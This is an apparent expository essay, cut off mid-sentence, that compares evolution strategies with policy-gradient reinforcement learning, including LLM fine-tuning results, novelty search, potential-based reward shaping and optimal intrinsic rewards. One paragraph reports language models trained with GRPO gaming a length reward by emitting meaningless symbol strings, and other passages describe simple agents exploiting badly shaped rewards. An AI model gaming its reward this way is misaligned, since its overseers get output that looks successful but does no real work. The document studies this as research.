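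## Selection as a search method: with a fixed score and without one

The five families used reinforcement learning to pursue an evolutionary goal, the spread of their genes. A designer can also do the reverse by using random variation and selection to raise an ordinary score that the designer has written. What to optimise and how to search for it are separate choices. Comparisons of "evolution" with "reinforcement learning" often change both at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

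### Estimating a slope from random changes

An evolution strategy makes small random changes to a program's numerical settings, such as the weights of a neural network, and moves towards the changes that scored well. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1960s, when it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Modern versions use the offspring only to work out which way the parent should move, and then discard them all.

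Let $\theta$ be the parent's weights and $F(\theta)$ its score. The computer draws $N$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$ from a normal distribution, multiplies each by a step size $\sigma$, adds it to the weights and scores the resulting copy. The estimated slope, or gradient, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

and the parent takes a small step in that direction.

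Suppose there is only one weight, $x$, with a score of $-(x-3)^2$, so that the best value is 3. The parent is at 0, $\sigma$ is 1 and the two perturbations are +1 and −1. The copies score −4 and −16, which gives

$$\hat g = \tfrac12\,[\,(-4)(+1) + (-16)(-1)\,] = 6$$

The true gradient is $-2(x-3)$, which is also 6 at $x = 0$. If the parent moves by a tenth of this, to 0.6, its score rises from −9 to −5.76.

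The match is exact because the score is quadratic. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that for any quadratic score, a pair of opposite perturbations gives the exact slope along the line through them. For other scores, the estimate can be wrong. If the score is $x^3$ and the parent is at 0, the same two perturbations, +1 and −1, give a slope of 1, but the true slope is 0.

The formula uses scores but no derivatives, so $F$ can be any number a computer can calculate from a program's behaviour, not just a sum of rewards for single steps. In the two rooms, where no Markov reward worked, Alice could run Bob's policy and score it 1 if he used both buttons and 0 otherwise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy for a similar reason. Its score depends on how a model's direct answer and a separate "meta answer" fit together.

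### Changing the weights or changing the actions

Policy-gradient methods, a large family within reinforcement learning, leave the weights alone during a run and vary the actions. The agent picks each action at random with the probabilities its policy gives, and training then makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely. In its basic form, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} G_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

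Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. $G_{i,t}$ is the return from step $t$ onwards in run $i$.

The two estimates are the same if a run consists of one action and the policy is "choose $x$, plus some normal noise". They differ when runs are long and networks are large. In a run of 1,000 steps, a policy-gradient method makes 1,000 random choices and scores each by the rewards that follow it, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't lower the score of a good move at step 500. An evolution strategy makes one random change before the run starts and, like the genetic algorithm on the grid, scores it only by the total reward. But it doesn't have to separate the effects of 1,000 random choices.

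*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 theoretical analysis that quantifies this trade-off. The complexity of searching over weights grows with the square of the number of weights, while that of searching over actions grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the length of the run. Doubling the length of the run therefore makes searching over actions 16 times as complex but doesn't affect searching over weights. On this analysis, evolution strategies should suit small networks with long tasks and be unworkable for networks with billions of weights.

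The early evidence was consistent with this. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues applied evolution strategies to deep networks and matched reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks and video games, though they needed more data. Qiu and colleagues say the 2017 study used 10,000 copies, but Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a maximum of 1,440. The networks in this line of work had at most a few million weights.

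### Credit for ancestors

Reinforcement learning can pass credit back along a run because the value of each state depends on the value of the next. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AGAR*, argue that evolution has no such chain between generations. A child is a new object with its own score, rather than a state its parent reached by acting, and no equation relates its score to the parent's. Evolution assigns credit only through survival, so a mediocre program gets no credit for an excellent grandchild.

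Li and colleagues study searches in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an evaluator decides which versions to keep. They point out that existing systems of this kind behave like a reinforcement learner with a discount rate of zero, because they value a program for its present score and its contribution to variety, but not for what it may lead to. Their own system, AGAR, adds an estimate of each program's value as an ancestor of later programs. On 19 tasks, with results scaled so that the best system on each task scores 1, two versions of AGAR averaged between 0.95 and 0.99, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the stronger of two rivals. These results don't establish that foresight helped, because the estimate comes from rules of thumb rather than observed returns, and the effect of a discount rate above zero is left to future work.

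The argument is right about written scores, but implicit fitness has a recursion. The number of descendants a creature has after ten generations is the sum of the numbers its children have after nine. This matters even if nobody calculates it, because a genome whose mutants tend to do well will leave more copies in the end. Survival assigns credit slowly, but it isn't short-sighted like ranking programs by their present score.

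### Broad hills and narrow peaks

An evolution strategy doesn't quite maximise the score its designer wrote. As Sarkar and colleagues explain, its estimate is the gradient of a smoothed score,

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,]$$

which is the average over the parent's neighbourhood. In the example with one weight, smoothing lowers the whole curve by 1 and leaves the peak at 3. Other landscapes change more.

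Suppose the score is 10 when the weight is within 0.1 of one value, 6 when it is within 2 of another, and 0 otherwise.

| Step size $\sigma$ | Average at the centre of the narrow peak | Average at the centre of the broad hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

Larger perturbations shift the advantage from the narrow peak to the broad hill, so choosing $\sigma$ is partly a choice of objective. According to Qiu and colleagues, Joel Lehman and three co-authors tested this in 2018 on a network with about 167,000 weights. The evolution strategy found policies that withstood random changes to their weights better than those from a method that estimated the gradient at a single point. This robustness is useful, but such policies may still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

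### Fine-tuning language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning continues its training on a particular kind of task. When a program can check the answers, a common fine-tuning method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an "advantage"

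$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

GRPO then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare this with an evolution strategy that standardises scores in the same way, but across perturbed copies of the model. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it loses most of the step-by-step credit that makes policy gradients attractive.

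Qiu and colleagues were the first to report successfully fine-tuning all the weights of a large language model with an evolution strategy. They used only 30 copies per update. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by writing $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. They tested seven models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Average accuracy rose from 8% to 44% with the evolution strategy and to 29% with GRPO, even though they tuned GRPO separately for each model and used the same evolution strategy settings for all of them.

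A replication by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, came out the other way. They used Qiu's code for the evolution strategy and a standard library for GRPO, and trained two models on four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. Both teams trained these two models on Countdown:

| Accuracy on Countdown (%) | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues (best) | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues |
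|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 14.8 | 56.4 | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 14.5 | 37.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 |

With Llama, the evolution strategy's result barely moved, while GRPO's more than doubled. With Qwen both rose, but GRPO's rose far more. What failed to replicate was mainly the weak baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation may be responsible. (They also write that the evolution strategy came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, which is not true of Llama on Countdown, where the gap is 22.)

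Later comparisons are closer. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, and the evolution strategy won each by 1.5 to 5.2 points. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged results over five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Plain evolution strategies reached 72.1%, GRPO 73.3%, and their own version, which puts extra emphasis on difficult questions, 73.5%. I don't expect either method to win by much when both are carefully tuned.

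### Same reward, different model

Even when two methods reach similar scores, they can leave different models behind. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and the same reward for correct answers, then measured how often a model was right on a single attempt and how often it was right at least once in 32. These are the averages over six tasks for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, after training on GSM8K:

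| | Right on one attempt (%) | Right at least once in 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9 | 80.4 |

GRPO improved single-attempt results more than the evolution strategy did, but the model lost some answers it could previously find with enough attempts. This is probably because GRPO reinforces answers that already work, which makes the model's attempts more alike. The reward did not measure variety, so this difference comes entirely from the search method. However, the evolution strategy lowered the single-attempt average of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 60.1% to 59.6%.

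The neighbourhood average may also make some reward hacking harder. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping its answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking that they were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a large enough penalty kept them near their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty. Their explanation is that a hack tends to work for one precise setting of the weights and fail for nearby settings. If so, the protection covers only fragile hacks. A model that answers every question with the same short wrong word may well keep doing so after a small random change to its weights, in which case the neighbourhood average is also high.

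### Thirty copies and billions of weights

Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies. The parent kept improving even though, for nearly all of the training, every copy scored worse than it did. It seems odd that so few copies can guide changes to so many weights.

The example with one weight shows how this can happen. A parent at 2.8 scores −0.04, and its copies at 3.8 and 1.8 score worse, at −0.64 and −1.44. Half the difference between the copies' scores is 0.4, which is the true slope. If the parent moves by a tenth of that, to 2.84, its score improves to about −0.03. The method compares the copies with one another, so none of them has to be fitter than the parent. When Dailey and colleagues moved the parent towards the best of the 30 copies instead of using all of them, it improved less. With smaller perturbations, more copies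 beat the parent, but progress was slower because noise obscured the small differences in score.

Most of each update is also noise. Dailey and colleagues estimate that an update moves the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. They conclude that language models tolerate surprisingly large random changes. *Hyper-ES* (2026) instead takes this kind of imbalance as proof that searching all the weights directly is "ineffective and unstable", and proposes a much smaller search space.

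Hoy and colleagues measured the noise over whole training runs. If an update is almost entirely random, the distance from the starting weights after $T$ updates should be about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\alpha$ the size of the update. With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, 4 billion weights, 30 copies and 100 updates per task), this comes to 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the fourth. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8.

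Researchers still disagree about whether this drift makes a model forget things. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and watched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fall by about 10% from its best value, mostly after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. In Hoy's experiment, the evolution strategy's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over four tasks, while GRPO's rose slightly. But the evolution strategy's score on a test of following instructions rose, while GRPO's fell. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi found to overfitting on a small training set. In their own experiments, skills outside the training task mostly survived, and they could undo most of the small changes to the weights without much effect on the task. Stopping early seems prudent either way, since the random walk continues after the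 score levels off.

Thirty copies won't always be enough. Ba and colleagues found that 16 copies of a model with 3 billion weights did almost as well as 64, but with 0.5 billion weights, 16 copies did clearly worse than 64. An all-or-nothing reward can also cause trouble, because every copy in a small population may get the same score, which leaves nothing to compare. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that standardising the scores can make small populations fail. With two copies, the better one always counts as +1 and the worse one as −1, no matter how much their scores differ.

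Sarkar and colleagues went in the opposite direction, to populations of over a million. The obstacle is memory, because a single layer of a large model may be a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, and each copy needs almost 17 million random numbers for that layer. Their method, EGGROLL, produces each table of random changes by multiplying a random column by a random row, which takes only 8,192 numbers. This greatly restricts how each copy can vary, but the average over many copies isn't restricted in the same way. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the restriction raises the sampling error (as a variance) by only 0.098% in a layer of this size. They also construct an artificial score for which EGGROLL moves the weights away from the best setting, so the method isn't guaranteed to work for every score.

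With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a model they trained by gradient descent (lower is better). The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

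### Selecting for being different

An evolution strategy still depends on a score that improves on the way to the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built mazes in which the score doesn't always improve along the right path. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a version in which an evolved neural network steers a simulated robot that can't see the whole maze. The obvious fitness score is how close the robot gets to the goal, but the maze has dead ends near the goal, and the right path leads away from it at first. A robot in a dead end therefore scores higher than one that has started along the right path, so selection removes the robots whose descendants might have solved the maze. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive.

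Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It sums up each robot's behaviour in a few numbers, here the place where the robot ends up, and selects robots that end up far from where others have. The novelty of a behaviour $b$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours seen so far:

$$\text{novelty}(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{distance}(b, b_j)$$

*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) uses $k = 15$ in its maze tests. The first robot to enter a dead end is novel. After 15 robots have stopped at about the same spot, the next robot to stop there scores almost nothing, and the search has to go elsewhere.

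*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used harder mazes of the same type to compare this with selecting robots for closeness to the goal. It also tested surprise search, which rewards robots for departing from predicted behaviour rather than past behaviour.

| Runs that solved the maze, out of 100 | Very hard maze | Extremely hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 0 | 0 |
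| Novelty | 85 | 48 |
| Surprise | 99 | 67 |

Random search also failed in all 100 runs of the hardest maze, so novelty search does more than explore at random. It uses a record of past behaviour to favour places it has not yet reached, and a closed maze has a limited number of these. However, the mazes were designed to trap searches that select for closeness to the goal. In an empty room, such a search would go straight to the goal while novelty search was still exploring the corners.

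One objection is that novelty search only replaces one designer's choice with another, because somebody still has to decide what counts as different. If robots are compared by where they end up, two that reach the same spot by different routes count as identical. If they are compared by their exact sequence of wheel movements, a robot can remain novel indefinitely by making new small movements at the starting line. Surprise search used a different measure of what is unusual and solved more of the mazes, which confirms that the measure matters.

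The reply is that a designer needs to know less to measure difference than to measure progress. To compare final positions, the designer must know that position matters, but not which positions lead to the goal, which is what the distance score got wrong. I find this convincing for the maze, although the goal there is itself a position, so the designer has already picked out the one feature that counts. For a task such as writing a good proof, it is much less obvious which differences to measure.

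A designer could also leave out the measure and let competition produce variety. In *Emergence of Novelty*, the designer still decides where the "sugars" go, scattering them at random over the maze. If each sugar goes to the first robot that reaches it, robots that follow the crowd find nothing left, and the designer needs no formula to compare their behaviour.

Selecting for novelty also works poorly when there are too many ways to be novel. If the maze has no outer walls, a robot can be more novel than its parents just by driving further away. Lehman and Stanley's remedy was a minimal criterion that a candidate must meet before it can reproduce. In the open maze, the criterion might be to stay within 50 metres of the start. Selection still favours the unusual robots among those that pass, but passing by a wide margin gives a robot no advantage.

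A minimal criterion, which sets only a pass mark, is closer to natural selection than a ranking is, because any organism that reproduces has passed, however it did so. The creatures that needed 60 units of energy to breed faced such a pass mark. But those that reached 60 sooner could breed more often, whereas a pure minimal criterion ignores speed.

The ancestors of a solution must be able to meet the pass mark. If no robot in the first generation passes, there are none to select. A requirement to finish within a metre of the goal may admit the robots in the dead end and exclude those on the right path, which is the same problem that the distance score had.

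## Choosing a reward that differs from the goal

Designers of reinforcement learning agents also reward signs of progress, because a reward that comes only at the goal gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Researchers call this shaping when the designer wants to speed up learning without changing the task. Shaping can go wrong, much as the distance score did in the maze, when the agent gets more reward from signs of progress than from reaching the goal.

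Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

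Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four places with the goal beyond the last one. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward step along the row, a forward step gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of 1, so without discounting the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating those two steps and never reaching the goal.

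Discounting can hide this fault. At a discount rate of 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the best policy is still to finish. At 0.999, shuttling is worth more, at about 501 compared with about 106 for going straight to the goal.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

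$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this doesn't change the best policy, add up the extra rewards over a run that starts in $s_0$:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and the same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and later terms. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left, and discounting shrinks the first part to zero as $T$ grows. The shaped return is therefore the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

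In Klassen's row, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has 9. A forward step along the row still earns the bonus of 3, but a backward step now incurs an extra penalty of 3. The table shows the undiscounted return starting from the first place.

| Route | No shaping | Bonus for forward steps only | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
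| Ten such detours, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential adds 9 to the return of every route that reaches the goal, so a detour lowers the return by the same amount as it did without shaping. With the one-sided bonus, the return goes up with each detour.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check.

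The theorem holds for any potential, even one that doesn't help the agent learn. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the shaped reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so an agent could choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew that function would hardly need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of it may help. Klassen describes a grid where attempted moves succeed 80% of the time. A place ten steps from the goal gets a potential of −12.5, because the agent will need about 12.5 attempts to get there.

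Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner can get the same benefit without any extra reward. Some reinforcement learners keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. If such a learner adds the potentials to its initial estimates, it makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping reward. This kind of shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates, which experience gradually corrects.

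### A reward for a particular learner

A guarantee about the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that will never find it. The agent may run out of time or lack the memory or computing power that the policy requires. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore look for the reward that makes a given agent do best over its life, even if that reward changes the optimal policy. They cite Ackley and Littman as precursors who evolved such rewards without a general theory.

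Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

$A$ is the agent, including its learning rule, memory and settings. $R_A$ is the set of reward functions that the agent could use, and $r$ is one of them. $P$ gives the probability that the agent finds itself in each environment, and $M$ here is one environment drawn from $P$. The notation $\langle A(r), M\rangle$ means letting the agent live in $M$ and learn from $r$, which produces a history $h$ of everything the agent observes and does over its life.

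$F(h)$ is the fitness of that history, such as the number of meals or offspring. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the histories that chance might produce in one environment, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over environments. The $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average fitness.

The total reward that the agent collects does not appear in the formula. The agent tries to maximise $r$ in the inner loop, but the outer loop selects rewards only by $F$. A reward function that always gives the agent little reward is therefore acceptable if the agent eats well.

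If $R_A$ includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward does at least as well as that copy. This follows from the definition and isn't an empirical result. The experiments test whether another reward does much better, and what that reward looks like.

### Thirst, boxes and bait

In the first experiment from 2009, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps it from being hungry for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water corners vary between environments but stay fixed within a life of 75,000 steps.

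The agent used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that updates its Q-values after every action. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one copied from fitness also penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it had little time to eat.

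The comparison was reasonably fair, because a reward that copied fitness could use any two values, one for steps that raised fitness and another for the rest. The best copies gave a slightly negative value for hunger. Since the agent's initial estimates were close to zero, an action it had tried while hungry soon looked worse than one it hadn't, so it explored. Copies that gave zero for hunger did very badly, probably because they lacked this effect. The reward with a thirst penalty did better than the best copy, so the penalty did more than encourage exploration.

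The second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. Opening a closed box leaves it half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 10% at each step. Food was available throughout life in one version, which lasted 10,000 steps. In the other, which lasted 20,000 steps, the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. These were the best:

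| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

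Both reward functions favour opening a box, even when the agent gets no food from it. The reward for a half-open box in the last column is negative, but higher than the alternatives for a hungry agent. The agent therefore ran between the boxes and opened them during the first half of its life, when they held no food. When food appeared, it immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate, whereas an agent whose reward copied fitness first had to learn that boxes contained food.

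With the best reward, the agent also learned to use both boxes. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and walking to the other box takes fewer. When the reward was a copy of fitness, the agent mostly stood next to one box and waited. With some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) varied how long an agent had to learn, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, and searched for the best reward for each lifespan. The agent lives in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer, and eating a fish is worth 1. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it past several barriers without eating it.

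| Lifespan (steps) | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | About zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives for 20,000 steps, it has time to learn but too little time afterwards to make learning worthwhile. The best reward then penalises eating fish, the food the designer values most, so that the agent doesn't spend its time learning to catch them. For longer lives, the best reward penalises eating worms instead, because the agent needs them as bait.

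When agents learned from the designer's values, even with the best constant added, fishing was worthwhile only for lifespans of about 40,000 steps or more. With the best reward, it was worthwhile from 26,000 steps. Beyond 40,000 steps, the best reward added a roughly constant 450 points, or 450 fish. When Sorg made the agent choose more of its actions at random, it was more likely to eat the worm on the way, and the lifespan at which the best reward began to favour fishing rose.

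### When the agent is limited

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied limits other than a short life. In their first experiment, a bird moves around three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is too far away to reach in that many steps, all moves look equally good and the bird wanders at random.

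Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. If $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place, this reward is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

which is 0 for repeating an action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. It makes the bird search the corridors systematically. In some cases, a bird with the best mixture of the two rewards did at least as well as one that had only the reward for eating but planned two steps further ahead.

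The gain from using a different reward disappeared when the bird did no planning, because it then acted at random whatever its reward. It also disappeared when the bird planned eight steps ahead, because it could then always find a route to the worm, so the designer's own goal worked as well as any other reward.

In a harder version, the bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world assumes that what it sees now is all it needs to know. Singh and colleagues ran this version for 10,000 steps in each of 200 environments. On average, a bird with a reward only for eating ate 1.086 worms, a bird that moved at random ate 60.51, and a bird with the best reward ate 408.70. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on doing something new and 0.147 on eating.

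Acting at random beat planning because of how the bird builds its model. After the bird finds a worm at the end of a corridor, the model predicts food there, but the next worm always appears somewhere else. Each wasted visit lowers the estimated chance of food in the old place without bringing it to zero, and in the model, actions the bird has never tried do nothing. So the bird keeps going back. The reward for novelty eventually makes another corridor look better, although the model remains wrong.

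Potential-based shaping could not have helped here, because the potentials would cancel in the bird's plans just as they do in the world. It can help a bird that plans only a few steps ahead, because the potential of the plan's final state still counts and can stand in for the rewards that would come later. Even so, Sorg reports that for some agents and environments the best shaping reward is worse than the best reward overall.

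Two more experiments gave the bird a model that was wrong in one spot. In the first, its sensors can't distinguish between two places in a dark room. A bird with a reward only for eating keeps walking in and out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the second, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird keeps trying to push past it. The best rewards in both worlds penalised places where the model's predictions had been poor, so the bird took the long way round. These are the results in worms per 1,000 steps, over runs of 200,000 steps:

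| World | Random | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Agent without the limit, or close to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the dark room and beside the fan, the new reward nearly made up for the faulty model. It did less well with the hidden worm, where the agent in the last column remembers which corridors it has already checked. A designer who can give the bird that memory should do so before adjusting its reward.

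Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the goal. This is almost true by definition, because no other reward can raise the score of an agent that already does whatever scores highest on the goal. Their only direct demonstration is the bird that planned eight steps ahead.

However, an agent counts as unlimited only if its knowledge is unlimited as well as its computing power. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, while an agent without that understanding can benefit from valuing food and sex. Sorg uses another of their examples, that many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. This fear may be useful in a species whose members are bad at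 telling snakes apart.

### Is curiosity a different kind of reward?

Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which is doing something for a particular outcome, from intrinsic motivation, which is doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours with no other reward. Later experimenters found that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

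In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis reject two ways of distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic reward. One is by whether the reward comes from outside or inside the agent. They reject this because an animal's brain generates all of its reward signals, and most of them depend on both the animal's internal state and its surroundings. For example, food is less rewarding to a full animal, and an animal needs something outside itself to be curious about.

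The other explanation is that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food or comfort in the past. If so, newborns should show little interest in exploring, yet children begin soon after birth. A learned reward also loses its power unless it continues to predict the original one, while exploring keeps its appeal even when it doesn't lead to food or comfort.

Barto and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in degree. The more directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success, the more extrinsic the reward. Even sex is only a predictor of that success, though a better one than childhood play.

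Their own experiments don't fit this scale well. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness, and the agent has to do each before it can eat. Opening a box leads to food more directly, because the agent eats on the next step, whereas after drinking it must still walk to the food. By their measure, opening boxes should therefore be more extrinsic than drinking. The labels seem to follow the everyday idea that thirst is a bodily need and opening boxes is play.

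A sharper distinction may be what the reward depends on. The reward for water depends on the state of the body. The bird's reward for novelty depends on its record of what it has done, so the same action in the same place can be worth 0 at one moment and 0.9 later. Barto and colleagues mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent for improving its predictions. That reward disappears once there is nothing left to learn, whereas food remains rewarding even when an animal understands it.

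Singh and colleagues do not accept dependence on internal states as the defining feature, and satiety is an internal state too. But satiety carries no information about what the animal has learned. Their framework explains well why selection would favour curiosity as well as hunger, and the difference between the two may well be one of degree in that respect, but it doesn't follow that the two rewards work in the same way.

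### What the designer has to know first

The main practical objection is that the best reward suits one agent in one range of environments. For example, an agent that learned from Sorg's reward for a 25,000-step lifetime would still avoid fish if it lived for a million steps.

A reward that suits a weak agent may even be dangerous for a strong one. In their last experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a standard problem in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer wants this done in as few steps as possible. The best reward at each step was about

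$$h - 0.1$$

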